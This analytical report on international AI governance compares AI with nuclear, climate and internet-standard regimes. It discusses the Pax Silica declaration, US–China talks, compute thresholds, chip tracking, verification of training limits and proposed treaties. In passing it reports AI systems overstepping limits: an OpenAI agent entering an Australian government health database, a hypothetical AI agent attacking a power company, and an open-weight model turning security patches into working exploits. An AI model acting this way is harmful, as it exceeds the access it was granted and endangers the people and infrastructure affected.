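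In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a smaller group that aims to secure the materials, chips and equipment AI depends on, with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The declaration refers to "super intelligence" or SI because Trump ordered the US government to use that name for AI (The Tribune, *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*).

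The signatories agree on what they need to protect. Their list covers sensitive technology, from software and components to the knowledge needed to produce them, and infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and computer networks. They promise to cooperate against theft and smuggling and to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover:

- policies that favour innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
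- cooperation on supply chains;
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security;
- the security and resilience of AI itself.

Unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the declaration has no common list of controlled goods and no conditions of sale. Each country enforces its own policies. The ten signatories do not include Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips, or the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. American law currently restricts the technology more than the declaration does. The day after the signing, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

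When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said the aim was to reduce reliance on suppliers that could exploit it, not to isolate any country. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the San Francisco Declaration by saying that AI should benefit all humanity. In VOA's (2026) paraphrase, she said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" and dividing countries by ideology. This position fits China's support for the UN, but it also suits China's interests, since the signatories are coordinating to protect technology that Chinese companies want to buy.

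Four days after the signing, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has argued that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful managing. American officials have been willing to discuss those elements directly with China.

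### The United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on two arrangements at their summit on 24 September 2026. One is a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The other is a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents, according to The News International's *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). For example, if an AI agent developed in one country attacked a power company in the other, a quick call could establish that nobody had ordered the attack.

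The channel was not working in mid-November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, VOA reported that sources had told Reuters the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would use those talks to settle how to warn each other of safety problems and to share ways of testing advanced systems. Afterwards he announced an understanding on a different subject, the role of humans in military decisions.

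Bessent described that understanding on television on 20 November. He said first that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow an autonomous drone to choose a single target. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government included the understanding in a written statement after the talks, so no text shows which version the leaders agreed on. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

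Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When reporters asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden was narrower but firmer, because the White House put in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

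Talks between two governments can cover much of the world's advanced AI without anyone else's consent, but they exclude other countries that an incident might harm. On the day of the Security Council's briefing, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia is in Pax Silica and the network of institutes, and it had a seat at the UN Dialogue, yet none of these bodies required OpenAI or the United States to tell Australia anything.

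### The bodies side by side

| Body | Who belongs | What it requires | Who checks | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints | Nothing of states | Nobody | A preliminary report and short briefs |
| UN Global Dialogue | Every UN member | Nothing beyond discussion | Nobody | The co-chairs' summary |
| G7 Hiroshima Process and OECD reporting | The G7 and the EU, with companies as volunteers | A voluntary code | Companies report on themselves | The code and companies' reports |
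| AI summits | Governments that the host invites, from 28 countries at Bletchley to more than 80 signatories in India | Nothing binding | Nobody | Declarations, company promises, the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Nothing binding | Members compare test results | Joint tests |
| Council of Europe convention | The 58 parties to the drafting, and other states by invitation | Binding duties on states that ratify, once five have done so | A conference of members reviews reports | A treaty text, with no ratifications in its first year |
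| EU AI Act | 27 countries | Binding duties on companies that sell AI in the EU | The European Commission and national regulators, with fines | A law in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Open to all, in China's 2025 proposal | Not specified | Not specified | A proposal |
| Pax Silica | Ten signatories of the November 2026 declaration | A promise to cooperate, with each country applying its own laws | Nobody | Two declarations and plans for five working groups |
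| US–China talks | Two countries | An unwritten understanding on military AI | Nobody | A dialogue, and an incident channel not yet working in mid-November 2026 |

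## How far AI resembles the three cases

Governments that want stronger AI rules often propose borrowing a mechanism from one of the older regimes, but those mechanisms depended on particular conditions. Nuclear suppliers could withhold reactors because few countries sold them, and engineers could leave internet standards voluntary because network operators wanted to connect. AI meets some of these conditions, but may not continue to meet all of them.

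### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Proposals for controlling the most dangerous AI borrow mostly from the nuclear regime. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

She also lists the objections. AI is useful across the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow technology. Software is hard to detect, companies do most of the research, governments disagree about the dangers, and nobody can predict how fast the technology will change.

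Backovsky and Bryson reply in *Going Nuclear* that wide use doesn't rule out a single agency, since the IAEA also deals with medicine, farming and law enforcement. They add that computing is physical, because it takes up space and uses energy. The point about wide use is only partly convincing, because the IAEA's many uses all involve nuclear or radioactive material, and AI would need an equivalent.

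Hatz defends the analogy differently, finding that researchers use it in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow vocabulary, as in "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal in which rival powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Others take warnings from it, such as the Baruch Plan's lesson that rivals will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Radical plans from the 1940s also make equally ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss.

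That is a good answer to critics who call the comparison useless, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to copy the IAEA. Hatz reports that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress that model's limits. She also reviewed only works that had already chosen to draw advice from the nuclear case, so their conclusion that it is useful is weak evidence.

### Few producers, with others close behind

The most capable models come from a handful of companies in two countries. In a 2026 table by the research organisation Epoch AI, models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic score highest, and the best Chinese models, from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, score somewhat lower. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

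Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills. Britain's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months for the same skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

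These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. If so, Epoch's four months would be nearer to eight, still much less time than governments usually need to agree on a treaty.

A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall it.

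The Non-Proliferation Treaty could fix its two classes of members permanently because a latecomer needed years and large facilities to build a bomb. An AI treaty could give today's leaders a special status, but followers would reach today's level within a year. If governments mainly fear losing a military lead, this short delay may be tolerable, because the leaders will have advanced further by then. If they fear that criminals will use AI to attack hospitals or power grids, the date a given capability becomes public matters much more.

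Policy partly determines how quickly open models follow. A few companies decide whether to publish such models, and the American and Chinese governments could stop most of them from doing so. China would have to take part, since many of the leading open models are Chinese.

### Chips as a measurable input

Researchers who look for AI's equivalent of plutonium usually choose advanced chips. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, describes computing power as detectable, excludable, quantifiable and dependent on a concentrated supply chain. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A registry could record each chip from factory to scrapyard, much as the IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material.

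Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method can't locate a disconnected chip, but a missing reply would be a reason to inspect.

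The comparison with nuclear material has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so border guards can't detect them the way they detect plutonium. Inspectors who count chips also learn nothing about copies of a finished model. And unlike stolen plutonium, which is enough for only a fixed number of bombs, stolen model weights can be copied any number of times.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability also keeps falling, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026). Suppose governments want to control models as capable as those that now take 10²⁵ calculations to train, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, training such a model now takes about 2,900 chips running for 100 days. The table shows how many chips would do the same job in later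 years.

| Years from now | If the need falls threefold a year | If it falls sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 970 | 48 |
| 2 | 320 | 1 |
| 3 | 110 | 1 |

The IAEA has used 8 kilograms as its threshold for plutonium for decades. An AI threshold would have to be lowered often, and at some point inspectors could no longer find the clusters that mattered. *The Closing Window* concludes that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough.

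Epoch's estimates suggest that real models have followed this path. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, took about a fifth of the computing used for GPT-4 in 2023, yet it scores far higher. It falls below the EU's threshold, while GPT-4 is above it. Part of the reduction may come from learning from other models' answers, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists among the ways around a limit on training. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, enlarge a model after training, or use more computing when the model answers questions.

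Training may also spread across many sites. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. The largest models are many times bigger, so distributed training doesn't yet threaten control of frontier training.

The concentration of chip-making may not last either. Studies disagree about how far behind China's chip industry is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a model of export controls in which very strict controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's own production.

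Inspectors could already visit data centres and monitor their electricity use, but the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and proof of what a developer trained, were still at the research stage in April 2026. Mauricio Baker, a researcher who studied nuclear arms control, argues that with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements would pose problems no harder than those nuclear inspectors solved. That seems plausible for the largest training runs in the next few years, but much less so for existing models.

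### Chips, models and markets as benefits

Governments can withhold chips more easily than anything else in AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls this the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime. The United States and its allies also coordinate controls on what chipmakers need, including design software, lithography machines and advanced optics. Most countries can't make advanced chips, so they would have a strong reason to join an agreement whose members could buy them freely.

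*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear bargain as a model for AI, since it gave states safe access to useful technology in return for limits on the dangerous kind. American chip controls don't yet offer that exchange, because no treaty lets a country earn access. Washington has restricted sales to several countries besides China for fear that the chips would reach Chinese buyers, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

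The rules also change with the US president. Chesterman recounts that the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, and that the Trump administration declined to enforce them. A government is unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors in return for a benefit that the next president might cancel.

Access to the models themselves is a weaker benefit. A company can cut off customers who use its closed model over the internet, but those customers can switch to an open model that is several months behind. Market access gives more leverage. Companies that want to sell in the EU have to follow its AI Act, and President Macron's proposed condition for market access would work the same way. This pressure works on companies that sell to the public but has little effect on a military system that nobody sells abroad.

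Payments would also affect some countries much more than others. The ozone treaty's Fund paid factories to switch chemicals, but most poorer countries have no frontier AI programme to give up. They want computing power and training, which richer members could provide at moderate cost. No fund could compensate the United States or China for giving up a lead that each considers vital. Withholding chips would also work less well on these two countries, because the United States controls much of the supply and China is building its own. Offers of money, computing power and training could persuade many states to join an agreement, but the United States and China, whose membership matters most, would need another reason.

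### Rules that coordinate and rules that restrain

Some AI rules resemble internet standards. If one company's AI agent uses another company's software, both companies gain from a common message format, and neither needs a government to enforce it. Shared test methods are similar. A company that has tested its model in Japan would like Britain to accept the result, and neither government gives anything up by using the same method.

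Once a government attaches consequences to an AI model's test result, such as barring models that fail from sale, each country will want a test that its own companies pass. Incident reporting is difficult for a different reason. A company that reports a break-in is embarrassed while its competitors learn from the report, much as networks that check internet routes mainly protect others.

Limits on training or military use require much more of states. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when they lacked a ready substitute. The great powers that agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, for example, still had nuclear ones. Chesterman notes a similar pattern in talks on autonomous weapons, where states better able to deploy them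 tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

Secrecy also makes inspection harder. Warheads still work after inspectors count them, but a hacking tool works only while its target doesn't know about the flaw it exploits. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect states to resist letting anyone list their hacking tools.

Restraint could resemble either the climate problem or the nuclear one, depending on how dangerous governments think AI is. Suppose two rivals are deciding whether to race for a powerful system. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −10, so if both race, each one's average payoff is 0. Any race also carries some chance of a disaster worth −100 to each.

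If a government puts that chance at 5 percent, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 10 minus 5, or 5. It will race whatever the rival does, as in Barrett's example of free riding. At 20 percent, racing alone is worth 10 minus 20, or −10, so the government would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. Two governments that both believed the 20 percent figure would mainly need inspections to reassure each other, while two that believed the 5 percent figure would also need rewards or penalties.

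Governments don't agree on any comparable figure. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and they think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

### Companies that hold the expertise

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and employed the scientists who understood them. Chesterman argues that private AI companies decide what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "called on" companies to respect it.

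Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, adds that companies can pay more for talent than a regulator can, and that they hold trade secrets the regulator would need. An international inspectorate would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspected. Pledge and review is easier to set up, and leading companies already publish long safety reports, but outsiders can seldom check what the reports say.

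Rules can be effective even when companies control the technology. Corporate engineers write many internet standards, and the few makers of CFCs were easier to regulate than millions of users would have been. But CFC makers could sell substitutes after a ban, while an AI company that agreed not to build a more capable model would have no comparable product to sell.

States also keep considerable power over companies, as American export controls show. Chesterman reports that concerns about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to arrange for officials to examine frontier models before release. But the arrangement is voluntary and the benchmarking is classified, so other governments can't rely on the results.

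### Speed

The Kyoto Protocol took seven years to enter into force. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, a computing limit set at the start of those seven years would be more than 2,000 times too high by the end. Backovsky and Bryson point out that the IAEA came 11 years after Hiroshima and say that AI governance can't wait that long.

Physical construction is fast too. Finke reports that a company completed one frontier data centre in about four months. He therefore recommends that members of an agreement limiting AI give four months' notice before leaving, so that the others have time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Nearly three quarters of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require longer notice, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months.

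The ozone treaty offers a partial solution, because its members can tighten existing limits without ratifying the treaty again. An AI agreement could set the procedure for changing limits and leave their levels to regular meetings. That would suit the technology, but governments would have to agree in advance to limits on something they value far more than refrigerants.

Lawmakers can sometimes move quickly. Schiff notes that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 surprised European legislators, who then changed the draft AI Act in a fairly short time. But the EU already had a parliament and a draft law, and negotiators of a new treaty would start without either.

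### Whether alarm leads to institutions

Chesterman argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chatham House makes the same argument about AI, citing the Chernobyl accident and the 2008 financial crisis. It expects a crisis to shorten the time for decisions and weaken vetoes, but warns that past crises have not reliably produced good rules.

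The argument is based on institutions that exist, so it leaves out crises that produced none. Hiroshima first led to the failed Baruch Plan and an arms race. An AI disaster could also persuade governments to speed up AI development. Regimes can also form without a disaster. Internet standards spread without one, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol while the cause of the ozone hole was still uncertain.

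The security incidents of 2026 have had some effect. By mid-2026, Chesterman saw signs that fears about hacking after Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview were changing governments' willingness to act. The Security Council's meeting on AI safety and the US–China incident channel both came after the Hugging Face break-in, though that doesn't prove the break-in caused either.

So far governments have mostly agreed to talk and to warn each other, and Trump still opposed global regulation in November. But governments have often responded slowly to alarming events. After Chernobyl, they took five months to adopt a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, but eight years to adopt one on the safety of power stations. The incident channel resembles the convention on reporting. The 2026 incidents also did much less visible harm than Chernobyl, so they are a weak test of how governments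 would respond to a disaster.

### A mixture of problems

Schiff compares AI governance with the regimes for aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software, and finds it closest to the climate regime because both have shared goals, national freedom and little enforcement. That comparison covers the institutions governments have built so far, but the problem itself has features of all three cases. AI depends on a scarce input, as nuclear weapons do. Limits on its development give states a reason to free ride, as climate targets do. Its technical formats, like internet standards, need little enforcement. The table lists what each mechanism needs and how far AI meets those needs.

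| Mechanism | Condition | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal duties | The leaders stay few, and other states gain by accepting a lesser status. | Partly. Two countries lead, but open models follow within months. |
| Inspection | Dangerous work needs a scarce input that inspectors can measure. | Partly, for now. Large training runs need many chips, but the number is falling and weights can be copied. |
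| Supplier groups | A few sellers control the input and agree on conditions. | Yes for the most advanced chips, though China is building its own. No for published weights. |
| Trade measures | Members can withhold something valuable at little cost to themselves. | Partly. They affect chip importers and companies that sell abroad, but have less force against the United States and China. |
| Payments | Donors can afford what reluctant states would give up. | Yes for most poorer countries. No for the leaders. |
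| Pledge and review | Outsiders can check what states and companies report. | Mostly no. Companies hold the evidence. |
| Voluntary standards | Each user gains by following the rule that others follow. | Yes for formats and test methods. No for limits on development or military use. |
| Limits that members can tighten without ratifying again | Members trust the procedure enough to accept future limits. | Untested. AI needs such a procedure more than ozone did. |
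| Any binding treaty on restraint | The main powers share a sense of danger. | Not yet. The incidents of 2026 led to talks and plans for warnings. |

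## Proposed AI agreements that try to combine breadth and force

Researchers have proposed AI agreements that combine several mechanisms from older regimes. Some proposals would admit any state that accepts strict rules and withhold chips or market access from states that don't. Others would start with the two leading powers, or divide the work among several agreements so that no single one has to be both universal and strict.

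### An AI agency with a chip agreement

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge copies the nuclear arrangement most closely, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards for the largest training runs, check that members applied them, and help members benefit from AI. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency found compliant.

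Each member would have to regulate its own companies. A company planning a training run above a set size would have to notify its government and assess the risks, and might eventually need approval before starting. It would also have to protect the model from theft and submit it to independent tests.

The agency would begin by comparing what companies published with what they had promised. Later it could monitor chips remotely, and eventually its inspectors could visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering. Belfield doesn't expect this soon, since the IAEA didn't have its model agreement for full inspections until more than a decade after it was founded.

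A reluctant state would join to get chips. Companies can't usefully stockpile them, because each generation is out of date within a few years. Chips also have fewer suppliers than nuclear goods. Belfield cites counts of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could control exports, and a chip registry could start with reports from only six companies.

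Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, which has the second most capable AI industry. He also expects critics to say that the agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He replies that American export controls already cut China off, and that his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

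That is a fair answer to the complaint about hostility, but it doesn't give China much reason to accept. China would have to open its data centres to an agency run by its rivals, in return for chips that those rivals could withhold again. The offer is more attractive to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips and can't make their own.

### Certifying whole countries

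*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries whose laws on civilian AI met common standards and whose governments enforced them. Each government would remain responsible for regulating its companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if the goods or their supply chains incorporated AI. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

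Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* would let a few major countries found the organisation with whatever minimum standards they could agree on. The standards would include the trade bans, so every member would have to apply them. Outsiders would then lose access to a larger market with each new member. This is how trade benefits could tip a small group into a large one in the models of treaty membership.

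One precedent for these proposals is civil aviation, where the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sets standards that governments enforce on their own airlines. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator judged that Mexico's oversight fell short of those standards and lowered its safety rating. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. The airlines lost business because of their government's failings, so they had a reason to press for reform.

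It is much harder to tell whether a product involved AI than where an airline is based. Customs officers can't see whether a shoe factory used an AI system to plan its production, and the members of the ozone treaty gave up on a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Certified countries could limit the ban to AI services and products that visibly contain AI, which would be practical but would put little pressure on a country that mainly exports clothing or oil.

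Certifiers may also be lenient with powerful countries. The Financial Action Task Force, another of the precedents, rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership but didn't put it on its list of deficient countries. An AI organisation that certified the United States or China for political reasons would have trouble refusing anyone else. Starting with low standards would make such favours less necessary, but the agreement would be shallower.

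The proposal also excludes military and intelligence systems, which Trager and colleagues expect to need a different approach. It therefore leaves out much of what rival governments fear from each other.

### Two leading powers first

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, propose an agreement that starts with the United States and China. It would stop companies from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

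The United States and China would be the first members of a council that runs the agreement. Other countries would join without council seats at first, though the council could add some of them later. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can change the rules quickly. But they want nearly universal membership in the agreement because they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, others might catch up within a couple of years.

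The limits would be far stricter than any current law. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025.

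If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. But if the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after three years the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ models in a little over two months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. They dislike this part of their plan, but argue that limits on chips would otherwise stop working. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This might be feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

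The council could offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure. It could also refuse them chips, impose sanctions and, if a state kept trying to build superintelligence, disrupt the work in other ways. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites shows the risk of such disruption, since it left inspectors with less access than before.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to accept the plan, but argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that governments could start with transparency and confidence-building measures. Arms control has often grown this way. But they also say that delay will make chips harder to track, so a slow start could undermine the strict agreement it is meant to prepare for. Even if both governments became alarmed, about 190 other states would have to live under rules that two countries could change.

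### A threshold based on computing power

An agreement among leading powers could fail at the start if one ratified and another waited. The ozone treaty and the Kyoto Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after states with a set share of the regulated activity had ratified. An AI agreement could set a similar threshold based on shares of the world's AI computing power.

Suppose country A has 50 percent, country B 25 percent, country C 10 percent, and all other states together 15 percent. The table shows whether the agreement could take effect if one of them stayed out.

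| Share required | Without A | Without B | Without C | Without all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80 percent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 95 percent | No | No | No | No |

With a two-thirds threshold, only A can block the agreement alone. B and C could block it together, because the remaining states would have 65 percent. With an 80 percent threshold, B can also block it alone, since the others have only 75 percent.

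The higher threshold protects A from being bound while B remains free. It also lets B demand concessions, as Russia did before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol. C and the smaller states gain a little influence, because A and B together have only 75 percent and would need some of them. To give the smaller states more influence, negotiators could also require a minimum number of ratifications, say forty. A and B would still both be essential, but they would also need 38 other states.

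The choice of measure for an entry-into-force threshold could matter more than the percentage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which about 1.1 million, or 6 percent, are attributed to China. The Chinese share may be higher, because some chips have no known owner and Chinese companies rent others abroad. If it is close to 6 percent, a threshold of 80 or even 90 percent of the world's chips would let an agreement take effect without China, which would make little sense for limits on advanced AI. Negotiators could avoid this by naming China and the United States as states that must ratify, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty named three nuclear powers.

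They would also have to choose a date for measuring the shares. If country C quadrupled its computing power while the other countries' stayed the same, it would have 31 percent of the new total. If the treaty fixed the shares at signature, it could still take effect without C.

### What inspectors could confirm

States may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't tell whether others are doing the same, as Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten examine eight proposals for checking compliance and divide the work into monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites.

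They think inspectors could monitor declared sites reliably if governments let them in. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared training job to see whether it gave the same result. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the power cut off.

Tracking new chips from the factory to a data centre also looks feasible because production is so concentrated. For example, only three companies make the fast memory that the chips use. Members could halt production at any factory that refused to take part.

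Hidden sites are harder to monitor. Using public sources, Epoch AI has located facilities that house about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips. It has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner doesn't always reveal the location. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. When Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all those below.

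The table uses these estimates to show how long a secret site would take to reach three of the proposed limits on training, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per chip per second.

| Chips at the site | Would satellites find it? | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless its owner hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
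| 100,000 | Very probably, though concealment is possible | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a site that satellites would probably miss could exceed it within a month. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes 10²⁵, and two other plans allow 10²⁷. Exceeding 10²⁷ within a year would take close to 100,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. Stricter limits are therefore harder to check, but a limit that inspectors could enforce with some confidence might allow models that worry the treaty's supporters.

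*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an expert panel that would lower the limits on computing when tests showed that a model had matched earlier models using less computing. Each reduction would mean that smaller secret sites could exceed the limits.

Tracking every new chip would help inspectors deal with hidden sites, because those sites could then use only chips made before the agreement, which would gradually become obsolete. This favours starting to track chips early. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure for satellites rests on one open study, so intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), argue that methods that are incomplete on their own could work together, but warn that more efficient training could weaken them.

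Governments could try some verification methods now on exported chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video inspections of data centres and requests that a buyer return particular chips at short notice, which a buyer who had resold them would struggle to do. Governments would still have to punish any violations these checks detected.

Inspectors could more easily verify how many chips a country has, or how large a model it trained, than whether that model meets an agreement's safety requirements. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from both sides can check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement shows in advance what harm an AI system might do.

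### Separate agreements on narrow subjects

Cihon and colleagues suggest that several small treaties might avoid the trade-off between breadth and depth. They cite a proposal to cover military AI through separate agreements on the testing of autonomous weapons, limits on their use, and liability. A powerful state that rejected the whole package might still ratify one or two of the agreements.

Each agreement would need only its own critical mass, which differs a great deal from one subject to another.

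| Subject | Whose participation would cover most of the problem |
|---|---|
| Human control over the launch of nuclear weapons | The nine nuclear-armed states |
| The largest training runs | The United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips |
| Warnings about AI incidents | The countries where leading developers are based |
| Autonomous weapons | The many states that make or buy military drones |

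Smaller negotiations also tend to be quicker. Cihon and colleagues cite trade talks in 1947, when 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut. In the round that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The later round covered many more subjects, so the number of countries explains only part of the difference.

The method of verification would depend on what the agreement covers. Inspectors could count chips to check a limit on training, but a promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches would be very hard to verify, because no state wants a rival examining its command systems. States might still make that promise because each benefits if the others keep it.

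The weakness of this approach is that states can pick the agreements that burden them least. Cihon and colleagues note that states with a technological lead in autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare have mostly opposed limits on these technologies, and dividing a treaty into parts doesn't change their reasons for doing so. A dozen separate agreements would also need a dozen sets of meetings, which small governments can't staff.

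A common framework with separate protocols could solve the staffing problem. Cihon and colleagues favour a flexible organisation of this kind if negotiators can design it well, and the ozone and climate treaties use a similar structure. States could join a weak framework first and the stricter parts later. But the framework can't make a leading military power join the protocol that limits its weapons.

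### Universal bodies for advice, small groups for rules

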